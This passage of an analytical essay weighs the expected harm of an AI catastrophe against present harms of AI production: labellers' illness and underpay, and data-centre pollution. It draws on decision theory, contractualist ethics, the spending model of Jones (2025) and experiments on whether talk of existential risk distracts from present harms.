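A government may be able to change the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, but a single donor or researcher usually can't. Suppose one person's work lowers the probability of extinction by one in a billion, from 1% to 0.9999999%. With 8.3 billion people alive, that saves 8.3 lives in expectation, which is slightly better than saving eight people from air pollution for certain. But the chance that the work makes a difference to whether humanity survives is only one in a billion.

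*Pascal's mugging*, an encyclopaedia-style entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that the case for such work is not fundamentally different from the case for voting. Suppose a vote has a one-in-10-million chance of deciding an American election, and the better candidate would do $1,000 more good for each of 340 million people. The total difference is $340 billion, so the expected benefit of the vote to the country is $34,000. Few people think a voter is wrong to reason this way, even though the chance of deciding the election is tiny.

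The comparison with voting is good, except that a voter knows which candidate her vote will help. A person working on AI safety may not know whether their work lowers or raises the risk, since research that makes AI easier to control may also lead companies to build it faster. If the work has a 51% chance of lowering the risk by one in a billion and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount, its expected benefit falls from 8.3 lives to about 0.17, and saving eight lives for certain would be far better.

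*Some thoughts on fanaticism* uses the example of seatbelts. The lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100, but the chance on any one journey is tiny. The essay suggests that people who wear seatbelts are following a policy to reduce their total risk, so they don't need to assess each journey separately. If a million people each lower the risk of extinction by one in a billion, together they lower it by a tenth of a percentage point, which saves 8.3 million lives in expectation. If each of them ignores effects smaller than one in a million, nobody acts and that benefit is lost, so it would be strange to give each person that rule while telling the group to act.

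If a million people gave the mugger their wallets, he would be no more likely to have magical powers. Work on AI passes this test only if the group's combined effort changes the risk, and the size of the total risk doesn't show that it does. 80,000 Hours thinks perhaps a few thousand people work on the most important dangers. If 5,000 of them lower the risk from 1% to 0.9%, each lowers it by an average of one in five million, which saves about 1,700 expected lives. If all 5,000 together lower it by only one in a billion, their position is much closer to Pascal's.

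### Risk aversion

People who dislike long shots often say they are risk-averse, but aversion to risk usually makes catastrophe count for more. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory in which a person gives extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. When there are two possible outcomes, its value is

worst + r(p) × (best − worst),

where p is the probability of the better outcome and r is a function that represents the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) is simply p, the result is ordinary expected value. A cautious person might use r(p) = p². If the risk of extinction is 1%, the chance of avoiding it is 0.99, which the cautious person treats as 0.9801. They therefore act as if the risk were 1.99%. Production harms, which are certain, keep their ordinary weight, so the break-even probability falls by half to about 0.0005%.

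The theory gives a very different answer if people apply it only to the difference they make. A cautious person who considers how the whole world may turn out will value a one-in-a-billion reduction in extinction risk at about 16 lives, twice its expected value. If they consider only their own contribution, they see a one-in-a-billion chance of saving everyone. Squaring that probability makes the contribution worth less than a hundred-millionth of a life, far less than saving eight people for certain. The first approach seems right for a moral choice, because the people who might die have no reason to care which donor or researcher saves them.

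Buchak's theory doesn't get rid of fanaticism either, as Beckstead and Thomas point out. Squaring turns a chance of one in a billion into one in 10¹⁸, but a large enough payoff still makes up for that unless value has a limit. The theory can also weaken the version of the argument that counts future generations. Surviving for millions of years in misery may be worse than extinction, and a cautious person who takes that possibility seriously may give it more weight than extinction.

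Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that people shouldn't consider risk one choice at a time. Over a long series of decisions, all but the most risk-averse would prefer always choosing the option with the highest expected value, because gains in some cases tend to offset losses in others. This gives a charity with hundreds of projects a good reason to tolerate failures, but it is a weaker guide to a risk that could end the series of decisions.

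## Can these two kinds of harm be measured on one scale?

The two kinds of harm can be partly measured on one scale. Air pollution kills people and an AI catastrophe would too, so a count of deaths covers some of the harm on each side. Trauma, poverty wages and affronts to dignity are harder to count. People who refuse to compare the two kinds of harm usually merge four objections. They may mean that no unit fits both sides, that many people's small losses shouldn't add up to outweigh one person's large one, that a total leaves out who wronged whom, or that it ignores who is rich and who is poor. The second objection gives data workers' claims the most support. On one version of it, their claims come first whenever the risk of catastrophe is below about 0.6%.

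### Values without a common unit

Two values are *incommensurable* if no common unit can measure them. *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (Chang 2013) traces the idea to the Pythagoreans, who found that no ratio of whole numbers gives the length of the diagonal of a square with side 1. The two lengths can still be compared, since the diagonal is clearly longer than the side. Aristotle thought that some goods were also too different to share a unit, though he hinted that money might work well enough for practical purposes. Governments similarly use money as a practical measure when they set the value of a statistical life.

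The philosopher Joseph Raz meant something stronger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* recounts his example of a person who could have a successful career as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem exactly equal either. If they were, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and it doesn't seem to be. Chang says such options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Other philosophers think the difficulty comes from the word "better", which has borderline cases just as "bald" does. All of them can accept that a large enough change settles the choice. For example, the legal career is better if the person would never find work as a clarinettist.

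Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, similarly argues that abstract values such as justice and mercy can be compared even though no unit measures both. For example, a state's just policy of proportional punishment does more for its legitimacy than a traffic warden's merciful decision not to write a ticket. She adds that when one thing is better than another, it is always better in some particular respect. A catastrophe could be worse as a loss of life while exploitation is worse as an injustice, so two people who seem to disagree about which matters more may be comparing them in different respects.

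Comparing expected losses, however, requires more than a ranking. To multiply a loss by 1% and compare the result with another loss, we need to know how many times worse the first is. Chang accepts that if values lack a common unit, expected utility theory and cost-benefit analysis are at best crude heuristics.

One way to avoid this problem is to count deaths and illnesses separately. On the illustrative assumptions used earlier, labelling makes 125,000 people ill each year, or 1.25 million in a decade. A 1% risk of extinction over that decade means 83 million expected deaths, about 66 for each case of illness. Anyone who thinks that dying is worse than five years with a moderate disorder can conclude that the extinction risk is the greater harm without saying how much worse dying is. At the sceptics' figure of 0.016%, there is still about one expected death for each case. But at 0.0004%,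 the break-even probability for data workers, there is only one expected death for every 38 cases, and the ranking depends on how many cases of illness are as bad as one death.

The exchange rate can be imprecise. Suppose someone will say only that a death is as bad as 5 to 500 of these illnesses. The break-even probability for data workers is then between 0.00003% and 0.003% a decade, and a 1% risk is far above that whole range.

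Raz also thinks that refusing to make certain comparisons is part of some relationships. He holds that a person who treats a spouse's company as something money can buy isn't capable of real companionship, though he doesn't claim that companionship is worth more than money. By analogy, a manager who weighs a labeller's nightmares against quarterly profits may already have the wrong attitude to her. Chang replies that such cases usually involve a threshold. People won't trade a friendship for a modest sum, but they would give up money to have a friend, so they are comparing the two.

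Human dignity may seem impossible to measure on the same scale as other things. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) argues that moral worth in Kant's sense can't be converted into a quantity that outweighs present duties. If this is right, nobody can justify humiliating a labeller by citing a large enough expected benefit. But the people a catastrophe would kill have dignity too, so this argument can't show that the labeller matters more than they do. People also weigh even human life against other goods. In Chang's example, an emergency doctor could save lives for 20 hours a day but works 16 and spends some of the remaining time on good meals. Most people don't think she has misjudged the value of life.

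### Whether small losses add up

Even with a perfect unit, we might object to adding one person's losses to another's. The philosopher John Rawls objected that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons when they treat a benefit to one person as making up for another's hardship. Contractualism, which Thomas Scanlon developed in *What We Owe to Each Other*, incorporates this objection. It holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and that each person may object only on their own behalf.

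In Scanlon's best-known example, which Bertram (2006) quotes in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, Jones has had an accident in a television station's transmitter room. His hand is crushed and he is getting extremely painful shocks. The station can't free him without interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, and the match has an hour left. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as his. Bertram joked that some Harvard philosophers might act now but that most people wouldn't share the conviction.

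A strict ban on adding up different people's losses gives strange results when the losses are of similar size. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism describes a case, based on Derek Parfit's work, in which either one person suffers agony for a hundred years or a million people suffer it for a hundred years minus a day. The one person has the strongest complaint because they would suffer a day longer than anyone else, but it seems wrong to spare them by letting a million people suffer for almost as long.

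Voorhoeve (2015) defends a compromise called *limited aggregation* in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*. On this view, many smaller losses can together outweigh a larger one only if each is close enough to it in size. His test is whether a person facing the smaller loss could permissibly save themselves instead of a stranger facing the larger one. A person could save themselves from paraplegia even if the stranger would die, but not from a headache, so enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death while no number of headaches can. In an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and philosophers, 64% agreed with him about both ailments. Another 31% thought neither could outweigh a death, and 4% thought both could.

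The compromise also gives odd results. Suppose a hospital can either save one person's leg or treat a thousand people's broken wrists, and we think it should treat the wrists. Now add one dying patient to each group. A broken wrist is too small to count against a death, but a lost leg may not be. If it isn't, the hospital should now choose the group with the leg, although we added the same thing to both sides. In *The relevance view*, Mann defends limited aggregation against Patrick Tomlin's charge that it breaks plausible rules of consistency. People can keep the intuition about headaches while doubting that anyone has found the principle behind it.

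None of these views puts the data worker first once a catastrophe has happened. Each victim has lost a life, while she has lost the equivalent of about a year of health. The victims have stronger individual complaints and also outnumber the data workers, so the conclusion is the same whether or not we add up harms across people.

Scanlon's example better fits a comparison between the people harmed by producing AI and the people who use it. A moderator who develops PTSD is roughly in Jones's position, and the millions of people who each get a slightly more polite chatbot are like the viewers. Limited aggregation implies that their small gains can't justify her illness, however many users there are. The comparison with catastrophe leaves out these benefits, so this conclusion doesn't affect its result, but it matters to anyone who defends the harms of production by pointing to the number of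 satisfied users.

### Claims before anyone knows the outcome

But people have to choose policies before they know whether a catastrophe will happen. An *ex ante claim* is a person's complaint against a policy, measured by that person's expected loss from it before the outcome is known. The table uses illustrative figures for both kinds of harm and assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live.

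| What one person faces | Expected loss in healthy life years |
|---|---|
| A 1% risk of death in a catastrophe | 0.4 |
| A 0.12% risk of death in a catastrophe | 0.048 |
| A data worker's 25% chance of a disorder of severity 0.2 for five years | 0.25 |

Which claim is stronger depends on the probability of catastrophe. At 1%, each person's claim against the risk of catastrophe is stronger than the data worker's claim against her working conditions. At 0.12%, the sceptics' estimate for the period to 2100, her claim is about five times as strong as each person's claim against the risk. The two claims are equal at 0.25 ÷ 40, or about 0.6%. That is more than a thousand times the break-even probability found by comparing total harms, because the number of people in danger no longer counts.

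The comparison understates the worker's case because the two figures cover different periods. Her 25% comes from perhaps two years in the job, while the 1% risk of catastrophe covers a decade. Over two years, that risk amounts to an expected loss of about 0.08 healthy life years per person, less than a third of her loss. But she also faces the risk of catastrophe. At 1% a decade, a decade without that risk would be worth more to her than a safe job.

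Nobody can offer the data worker that choice. A policy that lowered the risk from 1% to 0.9% would be a remarkable success, but it would give each person only 0.04 healthy life years, a sixth of what she would gain from a safe job. If we compare people's claims one at a time, protecting her comes before that policy, even for someone who accepts the 1% estimate.

The result changes again if we add together only claims of similar size. The gain of 0.04 years is about two weeks of healthy life, and the worker's loss of 0.25 years is about three months. If a person may protect their own two weeks rather than a stranger's three months, then everyone's two weeks count, and 8.3 billion of them far outweigh a million workers' losses. But if the risk is 0.016% a decade, as the sceptics estimate, removing all of it would give each person only about two days. Someone could reasonably say that two days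 are too little to count against three months, in which case the data workers would come first. Voorhoeve might not agree, because he restricts his argument to outcomes that are certain to happen and to natural harms that nobody is responsible for.

A serious objection to ex ante claims is that they almost vanish when a policy spreads a deadly risk over many people. At the upper estimate given earlier, air pollution from AI's electricity kills about 330 Americans a year, or roughly one in a million, so each American loses at most about 20 minutes of expected life a year. Measured this way, the claims of those who die are very weak, and far weaker than the data worker's.

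The size of a claim also depends on what people know. Suppose a firm will pick one of its 1,000 labellers at random to review all the worst material, and that person will certainly fall ill and lose a year of healthy life. Before the draw, each labeller's expected loss is about nine hours. Afterwards, one of them faces the loss of the full year. It would be odd if the firm could justify the plan in advance but had to abandon it once it knew who had been picked. A defender can avoid this by requiring a policy to be acceptable at every stage, which rules out the plan. But this requirement doesn't help people who breathe a data centre's pollution, because nobody ever learns which deaths it caused.

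Another problem with comparing ex ante claims is that a 1% chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of 83 million people chosen at random, because each person loses 0.4 life years in expectation either way. People disagree about which is worse, but hardly anyone thinks they are equally bad, since only the first could end humanity. This view also gives no claims to people who would never be born.

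Someone might avoid these problems by multiplying the worst loss that any one person would suffer by the chance that somebody suffers it. Pollution from data centres will almost certainly kill someone, so if that person loses ten years of life, the result is about 10. A 1% risk of extinction gives only 0.4, if the person who loses most has 40 years left. This method protects the victims of pollution, but it gives far too much weight to near-certain harms, because it ranks the certain death of one person with 40 years left (40) above a 90% chance that everyone dies (36).

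### What a firm owes the people it harms

A total of life years lost doesn't show how people lost them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism compares being tortured with suffering the same injuries from a lightning strike. Contractualists say the torture is morally much worse because another person inflicts it and it affronts the victim's dignity. Similarly, a labeller who develops PTSD because a firm misled her about the job has a complaint that someone with the same illness after an earthquake doesn't.

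She also knows whom to complain to. The almost 190 people suing Meta and Sama in Kenya want money from particular companies for particular injuries. If the companies wronged these people, they owe them redress, whatever the risk of catastrophe. A firm that exploits a worker also owes her something, even if she gains from the job on balance. If $4 an hour would have been a fair wage and the firm paid $2, it owes her $2 for every hour she worked.

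Compensating victims of pollution is harder. The owner of a power station or data centre is easy to find, but doctors can't distinguish the deaths its pollution caused from the many more caused by other pollution. Most victims of its carbon emissions live abroad or haven't been born. A levy is more practical than compensating individuals. On Muller's figures, it would have to be about $100 per megawatt-hour to cover the average damage. It would make companies pay for the harm, though the money might never reach those who suffered it.

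Chang explains that on moderate forms of deontology, the family of moral theories based on duties, a duty outweighs the general good up to some threshold, but not if keeping it would mean a global nuclear holocaust. An AI catastrophe would surely pass that threshold. But the exception applies only when someone has to break the duty to prevent the disaster, and paying labellers properly doesn't cause an AI catastrophe.

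An AI company could pay labellers more without cutting safety research by raising the money from its shareholders, who have much more money than the labellers and stand to gain from its products. Paying 10,000 full-time labellers $10 an hour more would cost $200 million a year, which could fund a lot of research, but even a very good cause doesn't entitle the company to take that money from labellers. If the company says it has to choose between wages and research, it can use the exception only by showing that no other source of money was available and that the research would reduce the risk.

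### Risking everyone's life without asking

People who count wrongs separately from totals should ask whether exposing everyone to a risk of extinction is also a wrong. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) begins with a family in a taxi. A bridge is opening ahead, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then about to release GPT-5, though unlike Altman, the driver asked the people he would be putting at risk.

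The comparison is exaggerated in one respect, because AI may bring people much more than five minutes. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson says he would accept up to a 2% risk of extinction from continued AI development, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model. If every release carried a 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than survival after 35 releases.

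Medical ethics requires a patient's informed consent, but as Häggström explains, no large project would ever go ahead if each of 8 billion people could veto it. Any weaker requirement leaves some people exposed to a risk they didn't accept. He therefore argues for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters know enough to judge it. In his view, no country had held such an election when he wrote.

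Imposing a tiny risk on others can't always be wrong, since everyone who drives a car exposes strangers to some danger. Häggström doesn't state the highest risk he would accept, but he puts the current risk well into double-digit percentages, far above that limit. Someone who accepts the lowest sceptic's estimate could think AI companies do no more wrong than careful drivers. On most estimates in between, the companies seem to owe the public a choice even if no catastrophe happens, just as a driver who jumps the bridge wrongs his passengers even if he lands safely.

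An appeal to wrongs therefore doesn't automatically favour the data workers. They have suffered injuries that call for compensation now, while the public has so far suffered only a risk. But the data workers at least signed a contract, however badly the firm described the work. The public never agreed to the risk of catastrophe, and neither did most of the data workers.

### Rich and poor on the same scale

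A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill shareholders and labellers alike, but the harms of production are less evenly spread. Many labellers live in poor countries, where much of the climate damage will also fall, while the companies' owners and best customers are mostly elsewhere. The earlier figures on pollution show a similar split within the US, where some households breathe dirtier air because of data centres that pay taxes to another state.

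Many people think a loss matters more when it falls on someone who is already badly off, but this extra weight would have to be enormous to put production harms first. A 1% risk of extinction means 3.3 billion expected life years lost in a decade, compared with 1.25 million for the labellers. A labeller's year would have to count about 2,700 times as much as the average victim's, or about 42 times as much at the sceptics' 0.016%. Most of the people a catastrophe would kill aren't rich either, so the extra weight would also increase the expected harm from catastrophe.

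Weighting matters much more for unfair pay, which cancels out in an ordinary sum because the client keeps the money the worker loses. If a dollar is worth 50 times as much to the worker as to the client's shareholders, each dollar an hour of unfair pay across 250,000 full-time jobs becomes a net loss of about $24.5 billion a year, measured in the shareholders' dollars. That is more than the top estimate for the worldwide damage from AI's electricity.

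If every worker were underpaid by $10 an hour and the weight stayed at 50, the loss would be about $2.5 trillion over a decade. This is an upper estimate, because the weight would fall as pay rose. Even at that figure, with each life valued at $10 million, the break-even probability for unfair pay alone would be only about 0.003%.

Economists often do the reverse and give the poor less weight. An analyst who ties the value of a statistical life to incomes will use a low figure for Kenya, perhaps $250,000. That values a healthy year there at about $6,000 instead of $250,000. If all labellers had Kenyan incomes, the same amount of illness among them would be valued at less than $1 billion a year instead of $31 billion.

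This also lowers the value of lives lost in a catastrophe, but by less, because the world's average income is higher than Kenya's. At a world average of $1.5 million per life, the break-even probability for data workers falls from about 0.0004% to 0.00006%. In the earlier calculation, the break-even probability for carbon rose, because carbon's price stayed the same while the value of lives fell. An analyst can therefore make production harms look larger or smaller by choosing which prices to adjust for income. Counting healthy life years equally avoids this problem for illness and death.

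### Critics who reject the calculation

Some critics think that better weights would not solve the problem. In *Against "Effective Altruism"* (2021), the philosopher Alice Crary objects to the idea that a person can judge what matters from a neutral position. She argues that people often need to share or take seriously the perspective of those who are badly treated before they can see what is wrong. Methods that reward measurable results also tend to undervalue movements that try to change institutions, because nobody can say in advance how much good a change will do.

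Her objection applies to the labellers' numbers. The labellers didn't choose the severity weight of 0.2, and they might choose a higher one. But if they chose the maximum, so that each year with the disorder counted as a year of life lost, their total would rise only fivefold, and the break-even probability would be about 0.002% a decade. Their testimony could affect the comparison more by showing that the harm is of another kind, such as deception or humiliation. Crary is right that a count of life years leaves this out. But unlike testimony, the count has the advantage of including people who have no movement to speak for them, and a catastrophe would kill many of these people.

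Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres are more suspicious of the argument's origins. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they connect the race to build artificial general intelligence with a group of movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and trace these ideas to eugenics. They argue that talk of saving humanity helps companies avoid responsibility for the people they harm now. They want engineers to build systems with a defined purpose, which can be tested properly.

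The history of an idea can explain why people find it attractive, but we can't use it to determine whether the risk is 1% or one in a million. The calculation for people now alive also doesn't depend on hope of a perfected humanity. The proposal should appeal to some people who fear catastrophe, since a system with a narrow purpose is less likely to escape human control than one that can do almost anything.

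Jecker and colleagues write that "ethics is about more than doing the math", and want first to ensure that people now alive can lead at least minimally good lives. Someone who holds this view can ignore the trillions who might live later, but not a substantial risk to people now alive, because dying in a catastrophe would also end their chance of a minimally good life.

In one objection, Loi and colleagues use expected-value reasoning against its usual conclusion. They suggest that human rights violations could weaken democracy, and that a weakened democracy might fail to cooperate with others against an existential threat. Present harms would then raise the probability of catastrophe, and anyone who ignored them would underestimate both the harms and the risk of catastrophe. Loi and colleagues find this route to collapse about as plausible as one through misaligned AI, but say empirical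 research is needed to find out whether longtermists really neglect such risks and how much that matters.

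## Does the larger expected loss settle where money and effort should go?

The larger expected loss doesn't settle where the next dollar should go, because the good that dollar does equals the size of the loss multiplied by the share of it the dollar removes. In the base case, the expected loss from catastrophe is about 900 times the damage from AI's electricity. A dollar spent on reducing the electricity damage therefore does more good than one spent on reducing catastrophe risk only if it removes a share more than about 900 times as large.

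Suppose a government has $100 million to spend. If it funds safety research that lowers the risk of everyone in the US dying from 1% to 0.999999%, it removes a millionth of a $34 trillion expected loss, a benefit of $34 million. If it cleans up power stations and removes 1% of the $37 billion of electricity damage, the benefit is $370 million. Cleaning up power stations does more than ten times as much good, even though the total loss is smaller, because the same money removes a much larger share of it. But if the research lowered the risk to 0.9999%, its benefit would be $3.4 billion. Nobody has measured which of these effects is more realistic.

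The best use of money also changes as a problem gets more funding. People tend to fund the cheapest good ideas first, so the millionth dollar usually does more than the billionth. This is why 80,000 Hours emphasises how few people work on the worst risks from AI.

### Jones's model

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, gives the most detailed answer to how much a country should spend on the risk. He begins with Covid-19, when the US gave up about 4% of a year's GDP to deal with an approximately 0.3% risk of death. He admits that the pandemic was short and that 4% may not have been the right amount.

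In his model, people choose between consuming their income and spending some of it to lower a one-time risk of extinction. They should spend until the last dollar buys exactly a dollar's worth of safety. Rearranging that condition gives

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v.

Here s is the share of GDP spent on reducing the risk, and δ is the risk. The value of a person's remaining life, v, is measured in years of consumption. At $10 million a life and $56,000 of consumption a year, it is about 180. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones takes 0.01 as a plausible minimum for η and 1% as the risk, which gives

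0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of GDP.

His baseline case assumes that spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk, lowering it to 0.75%. The best policy in the model is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. The best share falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, or to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. These figures don't count future generations. Adding one generation as large as the present one raises the baseline share to 29.5%.

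Jones then ran 10 million simulations with the risk drawn evenly from 0% to 2% and similarly wide ranges for the other inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that Jones concluded the US should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

In the model, spending nothing is best when the risk is small or money does little to reduce it. Lowering the baseline's initial risk to 0.1%, or making spending a fifth as effective, is enough to bring the best level of spending to zero. The sceptics' estimate of 0.016% a decade is well below 0.1%. The 33% depends on the ranges Jones chose, so it isn't the probability that spending would be useless.

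### A problem with the model's units

The large spending shares are inconsistent with the $10 million value Jones places on a life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years' GDP, or $134,000 per American. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 per person at that value.

The equations in the March 2025 version seem to mix two units of time. They compare ten years of spending with a life valued in single years of consumption, which makes safety look about ten times too valuable relative to its cost. The results Gilson reported in January 2026 are the same as in that version. If the units matched, the first dollar spent in the baseline case would buy about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend would be zero.

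Safety spending may still be worthwhile, because the baseline is pessimistic about the first few billion dollars. It assumes that even a trillion dollars would barely change the risk. In the simpler calculation, early spending can reduce the risk much more, and the result stays above zero after the correction. Multiplying 0.01 by 1% by $10 million gives $1,000 per person, or $100 a year for ten years. For the whole US, that is $34 billion a year, about a ninth of the amount Jones recommends.

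It is probably still far more than anyone spends now. A few thousand people work on the most important risks. If there are 5,000 of them and each costs $200,000 a year, the worldwide total is $1 billion a year.

These amounts depend on η, which Jones assumed and nobody has measured. If η is 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the corrected amount falls to $340 million a year for the US, less than the $1 billion in that illustration. If η is zero, the right amount is zero, however large the risk. Jones ends his August 2025 slides by asking which strategies would work, and suggests slowing down to invest in safety research or concentrating on AI with narrow uses such as medicine.

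### Cheaper ways to save a life

Even if safety spending is worth more than it costs when a life is valued at $10 million, as Jones values it, other spending may save more lives for the same money. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) estimates that vitamin A supplements save a child's life for about $3,500, preventive malaria medicine for $4,000 and malaria nets for $5,500. Jones's figure is roughly 1,800 to 2,900 times these costs.

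Charities that save a life for every $5,000 would save 200,000 people with a billion dollars. To save as many in expectation, a billion dollars of safety work would have to lower the risk of everyone in the world dying by 0.0024 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.9976%. A cost-benefit test that values a life at $10 million would require the same work to save only 100 people in expectation, so matching the charities is a standard 2,000 times higher.

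This objection is strong for an individual donor but much weaker for a government. GiveWell directed about $124 million to its top charities in 2025, and 1% of US GDP is about 2,500 times that. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year. Preventing all those deaths at $5,000 each would cost $3 billion, and the price per death prevented would surely rise long before the total reached that amount. A government that wanted to spend $34 billion a year on saving lives couldn't spend it all at GiveWell's prices.

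The objection also applies to money spent on production harms, because the estimates of pollution damage value each death at the same $10 million. A donor who drops AI safety because bed nets save lives for less money should probably not give to a campaign against data centres either.

### What cleaner power would cost

S&P Global's *Data center power* (2026) compares two ways to supply a hypothetical 627-megawatt data centre in West Texas. Power from a new gas plant on the site would cost $61 per megawatt-hour, and power from solar panels with batteries would cost $130 before any tax credits. Avoiding the gas plant's emissions would therefore cost an extra $69 per megawatt-hour. Neither system is fully reliable alone, because the gas plant would be out of service about 9% of the time and the batteries would run down during several cloudy days.

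Cleaner power for the 38 terawatt-hours that Muller attributes to AI in the US would cost $2.6 billion a year at $69 per megawatt-hour. It would prevent at most $3.7 billion of damage, or about $1.40 for each dollar spent. If a tonne of carbon dioxide does $50 of damage instead of $190, the benefit is smaller than the cost. The benefit is larger if the electricity being replaced is dirtier than Muller thinks. Wood Mackenzie's *Decarbonising data centres* estimates that US data centres emit 548 kilograms of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, which at $190 a tonne does $104 of damage per megawatt-hour.

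Cleaner power may cost companies nothing extra. In *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026) calculated the cost of waiting for power while expensive chips stand idle. Connecting to the grid can take more than five years in some regions, and suppliers quote waits of four to seven years for gas turbines. Solar panels and batteries are faster to install. Solar with storage was rarely the cheapest option on energy costs alone, but once the researchers counted the computing that companies would lose during construction, it was the cheapest they modelled in 85% of US locations, or 55% if gas plants could be built faster than expected.

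The benefit is real only if the clean power is new. A company that buys the output of an existing wind farm may leave other customers using more power from gas and coal. Rhodium Group's *Assessing Data Center Power Options with the Transition Acceleration Framework* (2026) gives its highest score to grid-connected data centres that pay for new nuclear or advanced geothermal plants, because nobody would otherwise build that capacity. Food & Water Watch, a campaign group, doubts that clean power is enough and cites a study in which solar-powered data centres had only 23% lower lifetime emissions than ordinary ones. That figure is hard to reconcile with Newkirk and colleagues' statement that electricity use generally makes up over 90% of a data centre's environmental footprint.

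Companies can probably afford the premium. Modo Energy, a consultancy, calculates that paying $125 per megawatt-hour instead of $66 would take 2% to 6% of revenue at the rates two companies charge for computing. Without new rules, other people may pay for some of data centres' growth. A report by Virginia's legislature, which Newkirk and colleagues cite, found that a typical household could pay $37 more a month for electricity because of new data centres. The Union of Concerned Scientists wants regulators to require data centres to pay the electricity costs they add and to use new carbon-free power.

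With a figure for cleaner power, we can calculate how much safety work must achieve to be the better use of money. In the table, we assume $10 billion of spending and count everyone in the world. We value each life at $10 million, except in the last row, where we only count lives.

| Alternative use of $10 billion | What it achieves | Fall in extinction risk that would match it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary consumption | $10 billion of benefit | 0.000012 percentage points |
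| Cleaner power for data centres | Up to $14 billion of damage avoided | 0.000017 percentage points |
| Health charities, if $5,000 a life held at this scale | 2 million lives saved | 0.024 percentage points |

Safety work doesn't have to achieve much to do more good than cleaner power. But it could still fall short, because reducing the risk of catastrophe by even 0.000017 percentage points requires research that companies use and that doesn't speed up the development of dangerous systems.

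### What better pay and counselling would cost

If labelling amounts to 250,000 full-time jobs, raising every wage by $2 an hour would cost clients $1 billion a year. Nearly all of that is a transfer from clients to workers, so the cost to society comes mainly from jobs that disappear. Suppose a tenth of the workers lose their jobs and earn 50 cents an hour less elsewhere. Together they would lose $25 million a year, while those who keep their jobs would gain $900 million. The loss would be larger in practice, since workers who lose their jobs may also spend months without work.

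Counselling costs less, but its effect is harder to estimate. If 100,000 labellers handle disturbing material, the earlier assumptions imply 25,000 new cases of illness a year, each taking away one year of healthy life. If independent counselling costs $1,000 per worker a year and prevents one case in ten, a company spends $100 million to save 2,500 healthy years, or $40,000 each. That is worth paying at the US value of about $250,000 per year of life. But GiveWell's charities save a year of life for roughly $125 if each child they save lives another 40 years. Giving workers less of the worst material might achieve more than counselling, because moderators who frequently saw it reported much more distress.

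A donor choosing between causes should consider these comparisons, but they don't excuse an AI company from improving working conditions, because it can pay for that without taking money from its safety research budget.

### Do the causes compete for attention?

Attention might be scarcer than money. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". That advice makes most sense if talk of doomsday crowds out concern for present harms.

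*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested that idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the US and the UK. Participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about either the existential risk, the immediate harms or the benefits of AI, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated outcomes of AI, including harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

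Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms rose by 0.18 points. In the second, participants rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which gives some support to the distraction theory. But that result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests, and there was no such fall in the third, larger experiment. In all the groups, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

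This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make people stop caring about bias. It is weaker evidence about labellers and data centres, which weren't the focus of the experiments, or about the effect of years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also points out that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, regulation and institutional agendas. A ministry with ten staff for AI policy can't assign all ten to both problems, even if the public worries about both.

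The available data on institutions mostly come from 2023, after extinction became a major news story that spring. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more extreme risks. In November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. Google searches for prominent AI ethics researchers and organisations were about as common as before, or more common. But three of the four sessions about risks at the UK's AI Safety Summit were on subjects related to existential risk. None of this shows what would have happened without the talk of extinction, since ChatGPT had also increased interest in almost everything about AI.

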